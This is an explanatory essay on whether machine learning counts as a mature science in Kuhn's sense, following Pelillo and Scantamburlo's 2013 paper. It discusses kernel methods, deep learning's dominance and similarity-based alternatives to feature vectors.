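# Pelillo and Scantamburlo on whether machine learning is a mature science in Kuhn's sense

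## The question and Kuhn's idea of a mature science

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn a task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers in the closely related field of pattern recognition look for regularities in data and use them to sort things into classes. Spam filters and face detectors come out of this work. In 2013, the computer scientist Marcello Pelillo and the philosophically trained Teresa Scantamburlo, both at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, published *How Mature Is the Field of Machine Learning?* They asked whether the two fields had reached maturity in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science.

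In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) held that a science matures when its members acquire a paradigm, an accepted achievement on which they model their further work. He called this acquisition "a sign of maturity in the development of any given scientific field". The question for machine learning is then whether its practitioners share a paradigm and, if so, what it is.

### The paper and the thesis

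Pelillo and Scantamburlo presented their paper at the thirteenth conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, held in Turin in December 2013. It appears on pages 121 to 132 of the proceedings. Scantamburlo based the fourth chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (2014), on the paper. The thesis is free to read, but the paper is paywalled. She writes "pattern recognition" throughout, but says in a note that much of the discussion could also apply to machine learning.

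Pelillo supervised the thesis. He researches computer vision and methods that compare objects with one another, and he edited a book on such similarity-based methods in the same year as the thesis. This background is relevant because he and Scantamburlo conclude by detecting a movement towards the kind of method he develops. The two continued to work together. Scantamburlo's page at Ca' Foscari University of Venice lists a joint 2015 article on whether pattern recognition is science or engineering, and a book on dependable AI that they edited in 2021. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (Pelillo and Scantamburlo, 2016), a conference tutorial for practitioners, gave the same answer with more examples.

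Few other researchers have discussed the paper directly. The university repositories of Venice and Trieste both list five citations for it in the Scopus database.

### How a classifier works

Much of what follows concerns a kind of program called a classifier, such as a spam filter. In *SPAM E-mail Database*, Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999) collected e-mails at Hewlett-Packard and marked each one as spam or not spam. A learning program can do little with a raw message, so they described each e-mail by 57 numbers. According to the research group SCI2S, which distributes a version of the data, six of the numbers record how often certain characters occur, three measure runs of capital letters, and the rest are word frequencies, such as the share of words in the message that are "make" or "address".

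Each of these numbers is a feature, and the full list for a message, x = (x₁, …, x₅₇), is its feature vector. The vector is a point in a 57-dimensional space, where messages with similar counts lie close together. Pelillo and Scantamburlo define a classifier as a function f: X → Y from the space of feature vectors to a set of labels, here +1 for spam and −1 for everything else. The learning algorithm produces f from labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each xᵢ is now a whole vector. In the simplest case, the algorithm picks a weight for each feature, and f adds up a message's weighted values and labels the message spam if the sum passes a threshold.

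A program could get every one of these examples right by memorising them, and it would then be useless on tomorrow's mail. Researchers therefore hold some examples back. In the version of the data that *Classification of e-mail into spam* documents, 1,601 of the 4,601 messages form the test data, which leaves 3,000 as training data. The learner sees only the training messages, and its error is then the fraction of the m test messages on which it gives the wrong label:

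error = (1/m) × (number of test messages with f(x) ≠ y).

Hopkins and colleagues reported an error of about 7 per cent, or roughly one message in fourteen.

A low test error is a reliable guide to performance on new mail only if the training and test examples come independently from the same fixed source as that mail, as the theory behind the procedure assumes. The legitimate mail in this collection came from the files of people at work, which is why, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase*, the word "george" and the area code 650 indicate a legitimate message. A filter that relies on "george" does well on the test data, which came from the same mailboxes, but it would do worse on mail sent to someone who knows no George.

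A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that many researchers share. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how one works. The data is split into a training part and a test part. Developers can do anything with the training part, and they compete to have their programs rank highest on the test part.

### From rival schools to revolution

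Kuhn trained as a physicist and took nearly all his cases from the physical sciences. His account starts with the period before a science has a paradigm. In the early eighteenth century, Kuhn writes, almost every important experimenter had his own view of electricity. Some took attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as the basic facts and treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally basic. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each school could explain its favourite effects but had trouble with the rest. Each author had to justify his foundations anew, and argued against the other schools as often as he argued about nature.

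Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to persuade the field to accept his theory, although the theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn concludes that a theory has to seem better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but that it never explains all the facts.

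Then normal science begins, and researchers stop defending first principles, build special equipment, and write short papers for colleagues instead of books for anyone interested. Kuhn calls this work puzzle-solving. According to the entry *Thomas Kuhn* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is like solving a crossword because the solver expects that a solution exists, that familiar methods will reach it, and that success depends mostly on skill. The accepted achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for a good solution.

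Some puzzles resist. Kuhn calls them anomalies, and for the most part scientists ignore them or explain them away. An anomaly becomes serious when it gets in the way of ordinary work, for instance by casting doubt on the theory behind an instrument that everybody uses. If such failures pile up and confidence goes, the field is in crisis. Among the symptoms Scantamburlo quotes from Kuhn are a "willingness to try anything" and a turn to philosophy and to debate over fundamentals. (By that measure a philosophical paper about the foundations of machine learning might count as a small symptom itself, though she does not suggest it.)

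The crisis ends in a revolution if the community adopts a new paradigm, though no rule compels it to. The new paradigm should solve the worst anomalies and keep most of what the old one could do, but some explanations may disappear. Kuhn later loosened this scheme. A crisis usually precedes a revolution but is not required, and a revolution can be small, affecting a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people and unnoticed by everyone else.

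### Two senses of one word

The book's weak point was its central term, "paradigm". The philosopher Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two different uses of it. In a Postscript dated 1969, Kuhn answered that most of the differences were inconsistencies of style. For example, he had sometimes called Newton's laws a paradigm and sometimes part of one. That left two uses he could not merge. He also admitted that his definitions were circular, because he had defined a paradigm as whatever a scientific community shares and a scientific community as a group of people who share a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, by its training, journals and conferences, and only then looking for what its members have in common.

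In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a concrete solution that serves as a model for further ones. Kuhn later called this kind of paradigm an exemplar. Physics students meet exemplars as worked problems, such as the inclined plane or the pendulum, and Kuhn thought they learn more from these than from the laws. The formula f = ma is only a sketch of a law. It takes one form for a falling stone and another for a pendulum, and students learn to write the right version by seeing that a new problem resembles one they have already solved.

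In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the community shares. Kuhn called this the disciplinary matrix and described four of its parts. The first is symbolic generalisations, which are formulas, such as f = ma, that members use without dispute. They often define their own terms as well as stating a law. The second is shared beliefs in particular models, which he had earlier called the metaphysical parts of paradigms. They range from the conviction that heat is the motion of the parts of bodies to the useful picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. The third is values, above all the demand for accurate predictions, preferably in numbers. The fourth is exemplars, which are paradigms in the narrow sense.

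Scantamburlo concentrates on the broad sense because the computer scientist Nello Cristianini had recently examined the field mainly in the narrow one. Within the matrix she selects the symbolic generalisations and the metaphysical commitments, and this leads her to the field's tacit beliefs about what a category is. She passes over the values, where agreement would have been easy to show because people who rank their programs by test error clearly all value measured accuracy.

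Scantamburlo takes her criterion of maturity from Kuhn's sentence of 1962, which he later revised. Even in the preface he warned that possession of a paradigm is "not quite a sufficient criterion" for the passage to maturity. In the Postscript he said that all scientific communities, including the quarrelling early schools, share the sort of thing he had called a paradigm. Maturity brings a different kind of paradigm, one that picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and ensures that really able people will succeed. This change, which Scantamburlo does not discuss, makes her case in the broad sense harder. By the later standard, it is not enough to show that researchers share an outlook, because members of an immature school do too. One would also have to show that the outlook keeps them supplied with puzzles they can expect to solve. Machine learning looks strong on this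 point (the spam data offer a fixed problem, known methods and a score to beat), but it needs separate evidence.

### Maturity, truth and good method

Kuhn wrote about natural sciences, and many people regard machine learning as engineering. Scantamburlo replies that the field is both science and engineering, so Kuhn's analysis can fairly be applied to it. The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished science from everything else by falsifiability. For example, a single white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, though no number of black ravens could prove it. Scantamburlo claims no right to judge machine learning by this criterion or any other that separates science from non-science.

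Her example is Aristotle's physics, which dominated for more than two thousand years. By Kuhn's criterion it was as mature as physics is today, though nobody would now call it a science in the modern sense. This would not have surprised Kuhn, who first read Aristotle as an inexplicably bad physicist and then, after careful study, as an excellent one. He also did not think that a paradigm brings its holders nearer to the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that later science is better because it solves more puzzles, and he came to deny that "nearness to the truth" makes sense at all. Calling machine learning mature therefore does not settle whether its beliefs about categories are correct, or whether the filter that relies on "george" will work in another office.

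This is far from what people usually mean by a mature field. In 1992 the journal *Machine Learning* ran an editorial titled "Machine Learning: A Maturing Field", in which the outgoing executive editor looked back to a first workshop of about two dozen people in 1980. Scantamburlo's own example of the ordinary meaning comes from the computer vision researchers Ramesh Jain and Thomas Binford, who expected a mature discipline to have experimental methods, techniques for comparing results and "theory that is based on realistic assumptions". They were complaining about their own field in a 1991 article, and Jain later wrote in *Research in Computer Vision (and many other fields)* that the article would still be relevant with a few changes.

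Scantamburlo thinks it too naive to equate being scientific with being experimental, though she grants that doing so would tempt one to answer with an emphatic yes. The public repository that holds the spam data had grown to 244 datasets by the time she wrote. Researchers had also moved from a single accuracy figure to statistical tests and to curves that show how many more false alarms a classifier raises for each gain in detection. But a field can meet one idea of maturity without meeting the other. Aristotle's followers had a paradigm and did very few experiments, and a field could run careful comparisons while its members disagreed about what they were comparing.

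Scantamburlo answers yes to the Kuhnian question in both senses, though a little more guardedly in the second. For the first, she points to the field's series of model achievements, and for the second, to its members' long-shared belief that things belong to a class because of certain essential features. She and Pelillo add that this belief is starting to give way to an approach based on similarity and relations, which is the kind of change Kuhn expected mature sciences to go through.

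## Model achievements: the narrow sense of a paradigm

If a paradigm is an achievement that others copy, machine learning has had several. Scantamburlo names neural networks, kernel methods and spectral clustering. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and learning adjusts the strength of the connections between them. In the 1980s researchers worked out how to train networks with several layers, and successes such as recognising zip codes drew many others to the approach. Spectral clustering sorts unlabelled objects into groups. It links each pair of objects according to their similarity, then uses matrix algebra to find groups with only weak links between them.

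Scantamburlo writes that achievements of this kind attracted "a large and enduring fraction of the community". She concludes that a field with "a whole succession of paradigms" is mature, but she gives this step little space and works through none of her examples. The kernel method is the easiest to check against Kuhn's description, because one formula contains most of the method.

### The kernel trick

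A classifier that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold splits the space of feature vectors with a flat boundary. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line, which cannot separate some pairs of classes. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. Any line with the first two points on one side also has at least one of the other two on that side. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that the perceptron, an early neural network, could not solve a class of simple problems like this one. Research on neural networks did not recover until the 1980s.

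One way out is to compute extra features. Replace x = (x₁, x₂) with three numbers:

φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

The middle number is √2 for the first class and −√2 for the second, so a flat boundary now separates them. But the number of extra features grows quickly. The 57 spam features give 1,653 products of two features (counting squares) and almost six million products of five.

The kernel trick gets the benefit of these features without computing them. Many linear methods use the data only through dot products: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. A kernel is a function that takes the original vectors and returns the dot product of the enlarged ones:

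k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y).

For the map above, the kernel is k(x, y) = (x·y)². If x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 4), computing the kernel directly gives x·y = 3 + 8 = 11, and 11² = 121. Applying the map first gives φ(x) = (1, 2√2, 4) and φ(y) = (9, 12√2, 16), whose dot product is 9 + 48 + 64 = 121. With products of five features, the direct calculation still needs only one dot product of two vectors of 57 numbers, raised to the fifth power.

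The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the rest in *How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods* (2026). Some kernels correspond to infinitely many features, yet the program never has to fit infinitely many weights. In many cases the best solution has the form

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

with one weight for each of the n training examples. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine, looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Most of its weights come out as zero, and only the examples closest to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, count.

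### What others could do with it

Shalizi points out that any linear method that works through dot products has a kernel version. A researcher could take an old method, rewrite it in dot products and replace them with a kernel. Principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few, became kernel principal component analysis in this way. Kuhn's physics students do much the same with f = ma. Kernel substitution also meets Kuhn's stricter 1969 requirement, since it kept giving researchers puzzles they could solve.

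One harder puzzle was which kernel to choose, since the trick works with any suitable one and provides no way to decide. Another was scale, because the basic method compares every training example with every other. That means 9 million comparisons for the 3,000 training messages in the spam data and about 1.7 trillion for a set of 1.3 million pictures. Students on the University of Michigan's SOCR data science course still learn why support vector machines stop scaling where some other methods do not. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht published a more efficient way to train support vector machines, which is a good example of normal science.

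Shalizi traces the mathematics behind kernel methods to the 1950s, and the oldest statistical use he has found is Emanuel Parzen's work on time series from the early 1960s. Parzen was eminent, but few seem to have followed him. "Kernel methods" became the name of a movement only in the 1990s. By then, according to Koch and Peterson, support vector machines offered both good results and mathematical guarantees about error. An achievement's content therefore doesn't make it a paradigm, since the same idea can be in the literature for thirty years before it becomes a model for everyone. Evidence of a paradigm has to come from what the community does with the idea.

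### Success stories and how to count them

For this half of their argument, Pelillo and Scantamburlo rely on Nello Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which analysed the contents of the longest-running conference series in AI. Cristianini argues that a research community seldom states its assumptions and values outright. It conveys them through its choice of success stories, which show what kinds of question and answer are appropriate. In his view, when the stories change, so do the community's goals, methods and expectations. He found that AI had gone through such a change, to an approach centred on data and machine learning. Scantamburlo calls it a move from a "knowledge-driven" to a "learning-driven" paradigm.

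Koch and Peterson tell one such story, about a speech recognition contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model trained on recorded speech. The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next. Such models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

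Cristianini's result supports Scantamburlo less directly than she suggests. He describes a change across the whole of AI, and at that scale her three examples belong to a single paradigm because they all learn from data. She treats them as a succession of paradigms.

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) divides the history of AI into four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence". The first two each ran into a bottleneck, much as Kuhn's paradigms run into anomalies. Expert systems needed people to turn specialists' knowledge into rules, which could take years. Machine learning removed that task but needed people to choose the features. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed much of that task too, because the networks form their own features from raw images or sound. The fourth paradigm consists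 of large pre-trained models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from general text and can then handle many tasks they were not trained for.

Dhar's fourth paradigm fits the narrow sense badly. He says its exemplar is the deep neural network, the same as in deep learning, and if researchers are still copying the same model achievement, there has been no revolution in this sense. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy revisited a network from 1989 and found that little had changed except the size, which is some evidence for continuity. Dhar could reply that researchers now build on the pre-trained model itself, which is a different exemplar from a network design. He also warns against assuming that the field has found the "right paradigm".

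Others have since applied Kuhn to language models. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, calls the prompting of large pre-trained models a paradigm shift in AI and language processing. *The Denario project* (2025) goes further and suggests that language models could bring about a paradigm shift in science as a whole, by changing "what it means to do science". The evidence up to 2025 is against a shift across science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers about 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025, and reports that many established trends in language, ways of reasoning and collaboration continued unchanged after 2022. These findings concern the sciences that use language models, though, and machine learning could have a new paradigm of its own even if other sciences do not.

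### Succession or fashion

A quick succession of model achievements might just be a series of fashions. Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, thinks that machine learning was prone to fashions, and that each family of methods became popular through some mixture of theoretical appeal, performance and hype. Koch and Peterson tested this on 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, and their counts fit his account. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and a more flexible kind of Bayesian model in the 2000s.

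Hype cannot be the whole explanation, because the older methods kept their uses. The blog post *machine learning futures 2* (2016) recommends kernel methods for classification with tens of thousands of examples, years after deep learning had come to dominate news coverage. Each family also had strengths the others lacked. For instance, decision trees are easy to explain, and support vector machines come with guarantees.

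A more serious difficulty is that AI had model achievements long before anyone would have called it mature. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems, and Frank Rosenblatt had the perceptron. John McCarthy built a school around formal logic, and Minsky built one around the idea that intelligence emerges from many specialised modules. McCarthy complained of "separate empires" that hardly talked to one another. Koch and Peterson call this period a protoscience and compare its schools to the tribes of a field without a paradigm. Yet these schools had their own achievements to copy, so the narrow criterion would make early AI mature too.

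Unlike those schools, supporters of kernels and supporters of neural networks in the 1990s could run both methods on the same examples and compare the errors. But this shared standard is one of the values that Scantamburlo passes over, and no single achievement supplies it. The argument from the narrow sense of a paradigm is therefore incomplete without the argument from the broad sense.

Even the shared standard was less neutral than it looks. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, call families such as deep learning and support vector machines "model-types", and describe how a striking success persuades researchers to commit to one. They give the example of two models, one better with few training examples and the other better with many, so that whoever fixes the amount of data also picks the winner. Deep learning triumphed on ImageNet, a very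 large collection of labelled pictures. In their view the result also moved the field towards tests with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. (To their knowledge nobody had analysed machine learning as a discipline from the philosophy of science before, which suggests that they had not come across the Venice paper of 2013.)

### More than one paradigm at a time

Kuhn expected a mature field to have one paradigm at a time. Scantamburlo makes an important concession at the end of her chapter: none of the paradigms she mentions, narrow or broad, "has really guided the research of the whole community", so Kuhn's picture seems too restrictive. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), a critique of how computer scientists borrowed Kuhn's word, shows how much he insisted on a single paradigm, and that he considered deep and frequent debate over methods and standards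 typical of a field that does not yet have one. By that criterion, the machine learning of the early 2000s, with its rival families, somewhat resembles the study of electricity before Franklin.

Kuhn allowed for very small scientific communities, so one could apply his account to groups within machine learning. Kernel researchers and neural network researchers would then each have a paradigm and be mature. But the question in the paper's title is about machine learning as a whole.

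Scantamburlo looks instead to two later philosophers, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, who allow rival frameworks to coexist. Lakatos replaced the paradigm with the research programme, which has a core of hypotheses that scientists defend and an outer layer of auxiliary ones that they are willing to change. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion are in the core and the procedures for measuring mass are in the outer layer. When a prediction fails, scientists revise the outer layer and keep the core. Several programmes can compete for a long time, and Lakatos judged each by whether its revisions led to new discoveries or merely patched up failures. Laudan's research traditions are looser sets of shared assumptions about what a field studies and how to study it, and he compared them by the problems they solve.

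Dotan and Milli find that machine learning researchers behave as Lakatos described. When a deep network fails, its supporters keep it and adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power. But Dotan and Milli note that a model-type does not consist of hypotheses in any straightforward way, so it is hard to say which claims make up the core. Laudan's version looks like the better fit, because a tradition includes methods as well as claims about the world. Scantamburlo leaves the choice between the two to future work. Either would remove the objection, but her "yes" relied on Kuhn's link between maturity and a paradigm, so anyone who gives up Kuhn's account needs a new reason to call the field mature.

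### The monoculture

The paper's reservation that no one paradigm guides the whole field was badly timed. The paper appeared in 2013, which *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats as the first year of the paradigm shift to deep learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition with an error more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and it ran on graphics cards built for video games. In 2013 leading researchers also founded a conference devoted to deep learning, the kind of new specialist venue Kuhn would have looked for as a sign of a paradigm.

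According to Koch and Peterson, the field then became an "epistemic monoculture", a term taken from the farming practice of growing a single crop. In their counts, deep learning papers multiply from 2013 while the numbers for other families stay flat, so the other families' share of a fast-growing field shrinks. They attribute this partly to benchmarks, because when a new accuracy record is the surest way to publish, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current record-holder. Money also mattered, because larger networks and datasets reliably gave better scores and large technology companies could pay for them.

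Benchmarks can also favour an unfashionable method over the established one. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took a striking result on a benchmark people understood to change their minds. The 1987 speech contest had helped an unfashionable method in the same way.

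The concentration weakens the reservation. In 2013 it was fair to say that no model achievement guided everybody, but that has since become much less true at the leading conferences. Kuhn's criterion concerns what researchers work on, so it still applies even though, as Koch and Peterson acknowledge, other methods are still in everyday use. They regard the narrowing as a drawback because it discourages work on models that are easier to explain or need less data. For Kuhn, such narrowing is typical of normal science. On his terms, the monoculture is better evidence of maturity than the succession of paradigms that Scantamburlo offered.

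This agreement does not extend to what counts as a good solution. When Rahimi and Recht received an award in 2017 for their 2007 paper, they used the speech to compare deep learning to alchemy, because practitioners could make it work without being able to explain why. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that avoiding a working method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost keys under the street light. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) objects that the field too often judges work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense ought to have settled such disputes, but they have continued among people who nearly all build the same kind of model.

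## Essential features or similarity: the broad sense of a paradigm

Researchers who disagree about what makes a good solution may still set up their problems in the same way. Scantamburlo looks for the field's broad paradigm in this common set-up. Practitioners speak of "feature extraction", "feature vectors" and "feature space", and they usually begin with feature vectors, as in the spam example. They then use the distance between two vectors to represent the difference between two objects. This approach continued through several changes of method. Linear discriminant analysis in the 1920s, perceptrons in the 1960s and kernel machines in the 1990s all work with points in a geometric space.

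Scantamburlo counts this vocabulary among the field's symbolic generalisations, one part of Kuhn's disciplinary matrix. The fit is loose because "feature space", unlike f = ma, makes no claim about the world. But she thinks the vocabulary comes with the belief that a classifier puts objects under one label because they share certain features. That belief would belong to the metaphysical part of the matrix.

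Scantamburlo relies mainly on the pattern recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe, who wrote in 1985 that "under all works of pattern recognition lies tacitly the Aristotelian view". He meant that the world consists of distinct objects, each with some passing properties and some lasting ones, and that certain lasting properties determine which class an object belongs to. Philosophers call the general position essentialism. An essential property is one that a thing could not lack. Šekrst and Skansi (2022), in *Machine learning and essentialism*, give the example of Socrates, who had to come from his actual parents but did not have to have brown hair. An essentialist about spam would expect a learning algorithm to find the properties that make a message spam.

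### Three sciences that gave up essences

If pattern recognition has an essentialist paradigm, it is old-fashioned. Scantamburlo describes how physicists, biologists and psychologists turned against essences, each group for its own reasons.

In physics, Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations by which physicists measure it. The length of a table, for example, is what one gets by laying a ruler along it in the prescribed way. Einstein's special relativity, which defined "at the same time" by a measuring procedure, had influenced him. In biology, naturalists treated species as fixed types until Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In psychology, the move away from essential features began with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who found that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances like those in a family.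 In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, in which some members of a category are more central than others. A sparrow, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Scantamburlo adds Karl Popper's claim that sciences have progressed only as far as they have got rid of the Aristotelian method of definition. She infers that machine learning may be doing the same, though she says how far the lesson applies is "clearly open to discussion".

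The analogy supports less than she needs. All three sciences gave up essences but kept measured attributes. A feature can fairly be described as a number that a stated procedure produces, so Bridgman's physics is full of features. Botanists after Darwin still told species of iris apart by measuring petals, and psychologists who rejected strict definitions still described objects by their attributes. The three cases are a good reason to stop regarding features as essences, but not to stop using them. The choice of cases also matters, because chemists still sort atoms by a property that looks very much like an essence, the number of protons. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79.

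One can also doubt that the field was ever essentialist in Aristotle's sense. A spam filter that adds up weighted word counts does not require any particular word, so two messages can both cross the threshold for spam with hardly a word in common. This is closer to Wittgenstein's family resemblance than to a definition. There is strong evidence that researchers shared a habit of using feature vectors, but the evidence that they shared a belief in essences is largely Watanabe's remark.

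### What a list of features leaves out

The case for similarity does not depend on the history, because Scantamburlo also identifies two practical drawbacks of the traditional approach. One is its reliance on vectors, which are hard to construct when experts cannot say which features matter, when the data mix numbers such as weight with categories such as eye colour, or when some entries are missing. The difficulty is greatest when structure matters. For example, two molecules can contain the same atoms in different arrangements, and a count of atoms gives both the same vector.

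The other drawback is the neglect of context. A feature vector describes an object in isolation, but people read the same mark as a B between A and C and as 13 between 12 and 14. Early work on reading printed characters used context, and in the 1980s computer vision researchers developed methods in which neighbouring parts of an image influence one another's labels. According to Scantamburlo, researchers largely forgot this work when statistical learning theory, with its elegant guarantees, became dominant.

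Pelillo (2013) makes the same argument in nearly the same words in *Similarity-Based Pattern Analysis and Recognition*. The book presents the results of SIMBAD, a European project that his university coordinated from 2008 to 2011. The project aimed to bring an emerging "paradigm shift" to maturity, so the forecast shift was also the goal of a research programme.

### Distances that fit no space

A similarity-based method starts from a table of comparisons between pairs of objects, but the table may not correspond to any arrangement of points. Suppose A and B are each at distance 1 from C but at distance 3 from each other. The route from A to B through C then has length 2, which breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that no detour can be shorter than the direct distance.

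Ordinary comparisons can also violate the triangle inequality. In his lecture *Pattern Recognition as a Human Centered non-Euclidean Problem*, Duin (2010) gave an example of human judgments in which two objects each differ from a third by 0.3 but from each other by 1. This can happen when the third object resembles each of the others in a different respect. In a chapter of Pelillo's book, Duin, Elżbieta Pękalska and Marco Loog discuss a measure that takes the smallest gap between two objects as their distance. A cup and a plate at opposite ends of a table are then both at distance zero from the table, though they may be a metre apart.

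Some tables of distances satisfy the triangle inequality but can't be represented by points in Euclidean space. For example, three villages might each be one kilometre by road from a central crossroads and two kilometres by road from one another. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because no detour is shorter than the direct route. But in Euclidean space, if two points are two kilometres apart, the only point one kilometre from both is their midpoint. The crossroads would therefore have to be the midpoint of all three pairs of villages at once, which is impossible. On a flat map with the villages two kilometres apart, the point equally far from all three is about 1.15 kilometres from each.

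Many standard methods assume that objects can be represented as points in a space. For example, k-means sorts objects into a chosen number of groups by moving each object to the group with the nearest average, which it cannot compute without coordinates. Support vector machines assume that their kernel is a dot product in some space, and a table of similarities may not meet this condition. A researcher can adjust the similarities to meet it, but this may remove useful information. Duin, Pękalska and Loog report real datasets in which the non-Euclidean part was essential for a good classifier.

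### Clustering without coordinates

The alternative is to work directly on the table. In the dominant-sets method, which Massimiliano Pavan and Pelillo developed, a cluster is a group whose members are similar to one another and dissimilar to everything else. The method needs only a matrix A, where the entry aᵢⱼ is the similarity of objects i and j and the diagonal is zero. Each object i has a weight xᵢ that measures how far it belongs to the cluster, and the weights add up to one. The method looks for the weights that make xᵀAx, the cluster's internal similarity, as large as possible, and it does so by repeating one update:

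xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) · (Ax)ᵢ / xᵀAx.

Here (Ax)ᵢ is the average similarity of object i to the current cluster, and xᵀAx is the average of this similarity over all the cluster's members. An object gains weight if it is more similar to the cluster than the average member is, and loses weight if it is less similar. The formula comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how successful strategies spread in a population.

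Suppose that objects 1 and 2 have similarity 0.9 and that object 3 has similarity 0.1 to both. Each starts with weight 1/3. Then (Ax)₁ = (Ax)₂ = (0.9 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.333 and (Ax)₃ = (0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.067, while xᵀAx ≈ 0.244. After one step the weights are about 0.455, 0.455 and 0.091. Object 3's weight is about 0.021 after two steps and below 0.005 after three. Object 3 drops out, and the first two remain as the cluster. To find further clusters, the user removes these objects and starts again. The calculation does not need coordinates, an average point or the triangle inequality, and the user does not have to fix the number of clusters in advance.

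In an earlier chapter of her thesis, Scantamburlo compared dominant sets with k-means. On Iris, a set of 150 flowers from three species, dominant sets had an error of 0.033, or five flowers, and k-means had 0.174. On the Jain data, 373 points that form two shapes in a plane, k-means did better, with an error of 0.217 against 0.383 for dominant sets. A psychological model that compares each object with remembered examples did best on the Jain data, with 0.034, but it had received one correctly labelled example from each group.

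These results are largely inconclusive. There are only two datasets, both small, and Scantamburlo used a hierarchical variant of dominant sets for Iris because it gave the best fit. More importantly, both datasets already consist of vectors, while the argument is about cases where no good vectors exist. Similarities computed from vectors cannot show what a method gains in those cases. She ran the test to compare pattern recognition with cognitive psychology, not as evidence for a paradigm shift, and she does not claim that it is complete.

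### Whole objects and human labels

Robert Duin of Delft, a partner in the SIMBAD project, made the philosophical case for dissimilarities in a 2015 article. According to Pelillo's (2015) summary in *Special Issue on Philosophical Aspects of Pattern Recognition*, Duin linked essentialism and anti-essentialism to different ways of representing objects, and linked dissimilarities to anti-essentialism.

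The technical reason is that features describe only part of an object. If a spam message and a legitimate one have the same 57 numbers, no classifier given only those numbers can tell them apart, but comparing the whole messages could. 37steps' *dissimilarity measures*, a page on Duin's website, explains that such overlap between classes disappears if only identical objects have distance zero. It also notes that dissimilarities calculated from features are only as good as those features.

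Duin thinks that people recognise things first and find the features afterwards. His example, in *The Origin of Patterns* (2021), is a study in which medical students, trainees and experienced pathologists had two seconds to diagnose each of ten images of colon tissue. The trainees and the experts were both right about 86 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the students. But the trainees searched the image before they reached a diagnosis, while the experts recognised it at once and then searched for confirmation. This shows when people become aware of their reasons, but not that their vision works without features, since it could use features they never notice.

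Similarity may depend on features even in principle. Blumson (2018) distinguishes two traditional ideas of similarity, one as the degree to which things share properties and the other as closeness in a space. If the first is right, a table of similarities summarizes features that nobody has written down. Blumson also quotes the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who thought that putting properties first leads to "grim problems" because no theory settles what counts as a property. So the philosophical question is open. In practice, Duin and Pękalska often return to vectors. They use an object's dissimilarities to a set of other objects as its coordinates, which lets them apply ordinary classifiers without discarding the non-Euclidean information.

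Šekrst and Skansi object to reading a philosophy of nature into machine learning. In supervised learning, they argue, the essences are in the labels, which people write. An algorithm that separates cats from dogs has learned to connect pixels with a distinction its annotators supplied. Even when there are no labels, people interpret the clusters. The features that work may also be accidental. One system, for example, recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. Šekrst and Skansi conclude that feature-based methods suit some tasks and similarity-based methods suit others, and that the choice between them is not evidence about whether nature contains essences.

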